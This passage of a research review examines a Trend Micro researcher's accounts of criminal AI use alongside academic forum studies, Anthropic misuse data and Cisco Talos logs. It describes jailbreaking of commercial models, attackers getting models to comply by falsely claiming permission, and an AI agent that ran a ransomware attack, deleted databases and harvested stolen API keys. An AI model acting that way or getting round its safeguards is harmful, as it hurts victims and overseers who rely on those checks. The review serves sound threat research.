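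"Nudifying" apps can produce a fake naked image from an ordinary social media photograph, so a blackmailer no longer needs a real one. The same technology has increased the amount of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, which makes it harder for police to find the real children who need help. In "virtual kidnapping", a criminal clones the voice of someone's relative from a few seconds of audio and demands a ransom. Companies also face impostors, including North Korean workers who use AI-enhanced photographs to get remote jobs under false identities.

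These examples show a wide range of uses but not how common each one is. The authors were less sure about OpenAI's Sora and similar programs, which make video from a written description. They expected Sora's computing requirements, usage restrictions and watermarks to hold criminals back only for a while.

In February 2026 Sancho and Huq turned to how attacks are prepared, in their two studies of LinkedIn profiles and public photographs. According to both titles, getting from this material to a tailored attack or scam takes 30 minutes. TrendAI says the main finding is that AI can organise scattered public information about many people at once. Criminals used to have to choose their victims because researching a target carefully took so much time.

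The studies cover what attackers could do, while the market reports describe what criminals are selling. The thirty minutes also refers to preparation time, and a well-prepared scam can still fail.

### His forecasts

In January, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote, "The 2026 outlook is not apocalyptic; it's incremental." They expected jailbreaking services to become more reliable and deepfakes to become better and cheaper. They also expected malware authors to keep experimenting with AI, but thought practical problems would prevent widespread use. They believed defenders still had the advantage but might lose it without investing more in their own AI. They sharply criticized AI companies that still regarded criminal use of their models as a marginal problem.

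Some people at Trend Micro expected less gradual change. In December 2025 Stephen Hilt and Robert McArdle, who have each worked with Sancho or on his team, wrote about a move towards autonomous criminal operations. According to TrendAI, they argued that agentic AI would fundamentally alter how criminal businesses work. Both forecasts could be right over different periods, since Ciancaglini and Sancho were writing mainly about a single year.

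Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini published *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime* on 18 November 2026. According to TrendAI, its central claim is that AI "has yet to create new cybercrime" but is making existing kinds faster, cheaper and easier to expand. The seven principles describe where AI is already having this effect and where its role remains limited.

The claim is more cautious than Sancho and Ciancaglini's July 2024 statement that deepfakes "enable new original scams". Both can be true if a new scam can still be an existing type of crime. Virtual kidnapping with a cloned voice, for instance, is a new version of the scam in which a relative is supposedly stranded abroad and needs money. The Japanese summary at TrendAI is more cautious still, stating only that no case of AI creating a new type of cybercrime has been confirmed so far.

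## Does other evidence support his account of criminal AI?

Other researchers largely agree with Sancho that criminals mostly use ordinary commercial AI models and that the effects have been gradual. Less evidence supports the claim he and Ciancaglini made in January 2026 that criminal AI had become industrial. That claim fits the evidence fairly well for spam and some scams, but not for hacking.

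### What criminals tell one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by three researchers at British universities, is the largest independent test of Sancho's account. The researchers searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from a description in plain language). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two people then analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

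They found that AI had given most offenders little benefit. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, and they rarely knew enough to find and fix a model's mistakes. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine work, much as they would in a legitimate job. Forum members had more success with bulk text and images. They filled websites with articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, wrote cheap e-books and kept romance scams going. These schemes had always paid very little per page or victim, so the people running them had automated what they could long before ChatGPT.

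Much of this matches Sancho's reports. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream products, not tools made for crime. Many forum members asked for free access to WormGPT and its rivals, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do just as well. From early 2024, members discussed these products less and turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Sancho and Ciancaglini reported the same change in May 2024.

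The two accounts differ on jailbreaking. Sancho and Ciancaglini expected jailbreaking services to become more reliable during 2026. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 members struggled to find jailbreaks, and that most stopped working within days or a week. They concluded that AI companies' safeguards help, even when a determined person can get past them, because they make large-scale abuse slower and more expensive. Both could be right if people pay for jailbreaking services because they can no longer find jailbreaks themselves.

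The evidence on deepfakes is harder to compare. Sancho and Ciancaglini had found sellers helping customers defeat banks' identity checks. Hughes and colleagues saw some talk of using fake images to verify accounts, but most of what they read about deepfakes repeated news reports. They suspect that the groups committing this kind of fraud are more professional and don't discuss it on open forums.

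The clearest disagreement is about scale. Hughes and colleagues argue that cybercrime was already industrial before ChatGPT, with specialised suppliers, automated tools and poorly paid staff, and that AI has intensified that system without transforming it. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that they see a more pressing danger in legitimate companies adopting badly secured AI products than in criminals' own use of AI.

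They later extended the sample to July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January, large numbers of forum members had taken up Claude for programming. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who did finish a program couldn't make money from it. "Gradual" therefore describes the effects of AI better than it describes how fast criminals adopted it in 2026.

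A smaller study led from Montreal covers more exclusive forums. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched discussions from January to July 2025 collected by Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. The search returned 12,707 threads, from which they chose 163 conversations on 21 forums. Some of these forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

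The most common theme was the misuse of legal AI products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about such products. The researchers also counted 27 AI products made for criminals, but 21 came up only once or twice. Xanthorox, which Sancho and his co-authors later tested, was one of the 21, so it seems to have drawn more interest from journalists than from criminals.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage" in the first half of 2025. If Ciancaglini and Sancho's January claim is right, that use became industrial within about six months. Hughes and colleagues saw no such change in hacking by December. The evidence on scams supports the claim better. Members of the Montreal forums were planning automated call centres with synthetic voices, and early evidence from the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis, cited by Dupont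 and colleagues, suggests that AI makes online scams larger and more profitable. Dupont and colleagues want more data before deciding whether this is a general change or the work of a few innovators.

Neither study cites Sancho. Where the academics agree with him, they reached the same conclusion from different material.

### Evidence of heavier use in 2026

The most dramatic case is JadePuffer, the cloud security company Sysdig's name for an attacker who used an AI agent to carry out a ransomware attack. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent broke into one server, then attacked its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent had a working fix 31 seconds later. None of the techniques was new, and some of the weaknesses it exploited were years old.

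The agent never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying the ransom. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programmers' documentation, and Sysdig could not tell whether the model had copied it or the attacker controlled it.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks a human directed the agent and behaved like an amateur. If Walton is right, the case is directly relevant to the ordinary criminals Sancho writes about, and it is evidence against the view that beginners gain little from AI, since this one did serious damage. But it is a single case, and the attacker may have earned nothing from it.

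JadePuffer also weakens one of Ciancaglini and Sancho's arguments. They doubted that malware dependent on an AI provider would spread, because the provider can cancel the attacker's access key. JadePuffer's agent searched the first server for other people's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other services. An attacker with several stolen keys can switch to another when a provider cancels one.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, has more direct evidence of private use. It collected logs from attackers' own machines that show what they asked their coding assistants. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that attackers' use of AI is "exploding". They used it to write malware, expand their operations and look for flaws in software. The logs cover both beginners and experts, so they are relevant to ordinary criminals, though they probably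 over-represent careless ones. Beginners produced malicious programs that worked but had few features and were hard to improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI helps people most when they are already skilled.

However, Biasini contradicts them on safeguards. The attackers in the logs usually got the model to comply just by telling it they had permission. The disagreement may partly be because the logs come from people who kept using AI, while the forums also include people who gave up.

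The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reviewed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

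Most of these users were preparing attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 used Claude to write malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. The least skilled users tried almost as many different techniques on average (about 16) as the most skilled (about 20), but these counts don't show how many techniques succeeded.

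The accounts include those of many low- and mid-skilled users and of the state-sponsored spies whose campaign Ciancaglini and Sancho had set apart from ordinary crime. That campaign received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Everyone in the sample used Claude, so the sample can't show whether criminals in general prefer commercial models.

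Walton addresses that point more usefully in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, where he said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take more expertise and computing power to run. This supports Sancho's explanation, but Axios also reports that open models are catching up in hacking ability, so the preference may not last.

Anthropic published another review of misuse in September 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) discusses the review's section on cyberattacks under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini reached much the same conclusion two months later.

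### Hilt and McArdle's forecast

Sancho's colleagues Hilt and McArdle expect AI to do far more than make attacks cheaper. In their December 2025 report, they predict three stages. At first, AI speeds up existing crimes. Criminals then begin trading specialised agents, and a central program plans each attack and assigns the agents their tasks. Eventually, whole criminal businesses run without their creators and rebuild their own servers when police shut some down.

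The forecast relies on Trend Micro's "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption". The article's text does not list the laws, but it explains that together they mean criminals adopt a technology quickly only when it meets three conditions at once. McArdle's remark in Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes* illustrates the reasoning: "Criminals want an easy life." He believes technology changes constantly but criminals hardly change.

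Hilt and McArdle expect criminals to rush suddenly to adopt a technology if it meets all three conditions while older methods are becoming less profitable. They call this a "nexus event" and cite cryptocurrency, which transformed ransomware, as a precedent. They think criminals are ready for another such event because ransomware succeeds less often than it used to, and that one leading gang could set it off by showing that agents make money.

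To show what was possible, Hilt and McArdle built prototypes, including one that sorted stolen company data and wrote personalised extortion emails to executives. Prototypes by professional researchers are weak evidence of what criminals are doing, and Hilt and McArdle themselves say that most criminals are still experimenting with basic AI. So they agree with Sancho about the present and differ mainly about what comes next. Even that difference is unclear, because in ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*, McArdle says the real risk is "slow, unstoppable automation" rather than a sudden explosion of crime, which is hard to reconcile with a nexus event.

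Ryan Flores, another leader of Sancho's team, made a bolder forecast. He predicted in a Trend Micro press release (2025) that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime became fully automated. The evidence up to the summer doesn't support this. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents for running criminal operations before 2026, and afterwards mainly agents for dull administrative work and bots. JadePuffer was highly automated, but the attacker lost the decryption key, so the attack hardly showed other gangs how to make money. Sancho and Ciancaglini's forecast of incremental change has been more accurate so far.

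### The case against company research, and for it

Trend Micro sells protection against the threats its researchers describe, and Hilt and McArdle end their article by recommending the company's products. Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Dupont and colleagues complain that the industry markets through fear, but their main example of exaggeration is a report from MIT's business school, which claimed that AI was involved in 80% of ransomware. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the report.

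Sancho's record partly answers the objection. He and Ciancaglini said in 2023 that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground, and he later helped show that Xanthorox was mostly someone else's model. A researcher who only wanted to frighten customers would not have written either report. The January claim about industrialisation is more open to suspicion because it made the threat sound larger.

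Readers also can't easily check what Sancho saw. Other academics can apply for access to CrimeBB under a licence, but Hughes and colleagues note that security companies and AI providers generally keep their data private.

Forum studies have the opposite weakness. Academics can recheck the posts, but the posts may not show important criminal uses of AI, because successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet and some have moved to private groups. Dupont and colleagues add that some forum members are undercover security analysts. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or teaching others to use them. That is a good argument about mass-market tools, but it is weaker for a gang that builds its own, since selling them would only help its competitors.

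Companies can see some of this private activity. Talos had the attackers' prompts, Anthropic had their accounts, and Google could confirm that Xanthorox was using its models. Even the Montreal academics depended on a company, Flare, which employs Paquette, one of the three authors. They write that Flare's collection, which takes in about 150,000 forum and marketplace posts a day, is beyond what a university could build and maintain.

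Hughes and colleagues describe a study for which Zilong Lin and other academics gained access to criminal AI services in 2023. Lin's group examined 212 services and found that they relied on only eight underlying ones. This is good independent support for Sancho's view that most sellers repackage other people's models, although the market has changed since.

Sancho's work has some readers outside the security industry, including people who write for policymakers. Maras cites *Hype vs. Reality* in the 2026 UNICRI essay. The citation doesn't confirm Sancho's findings, though, and UNICRI had already worked with Trend Micro on the 2020 report.
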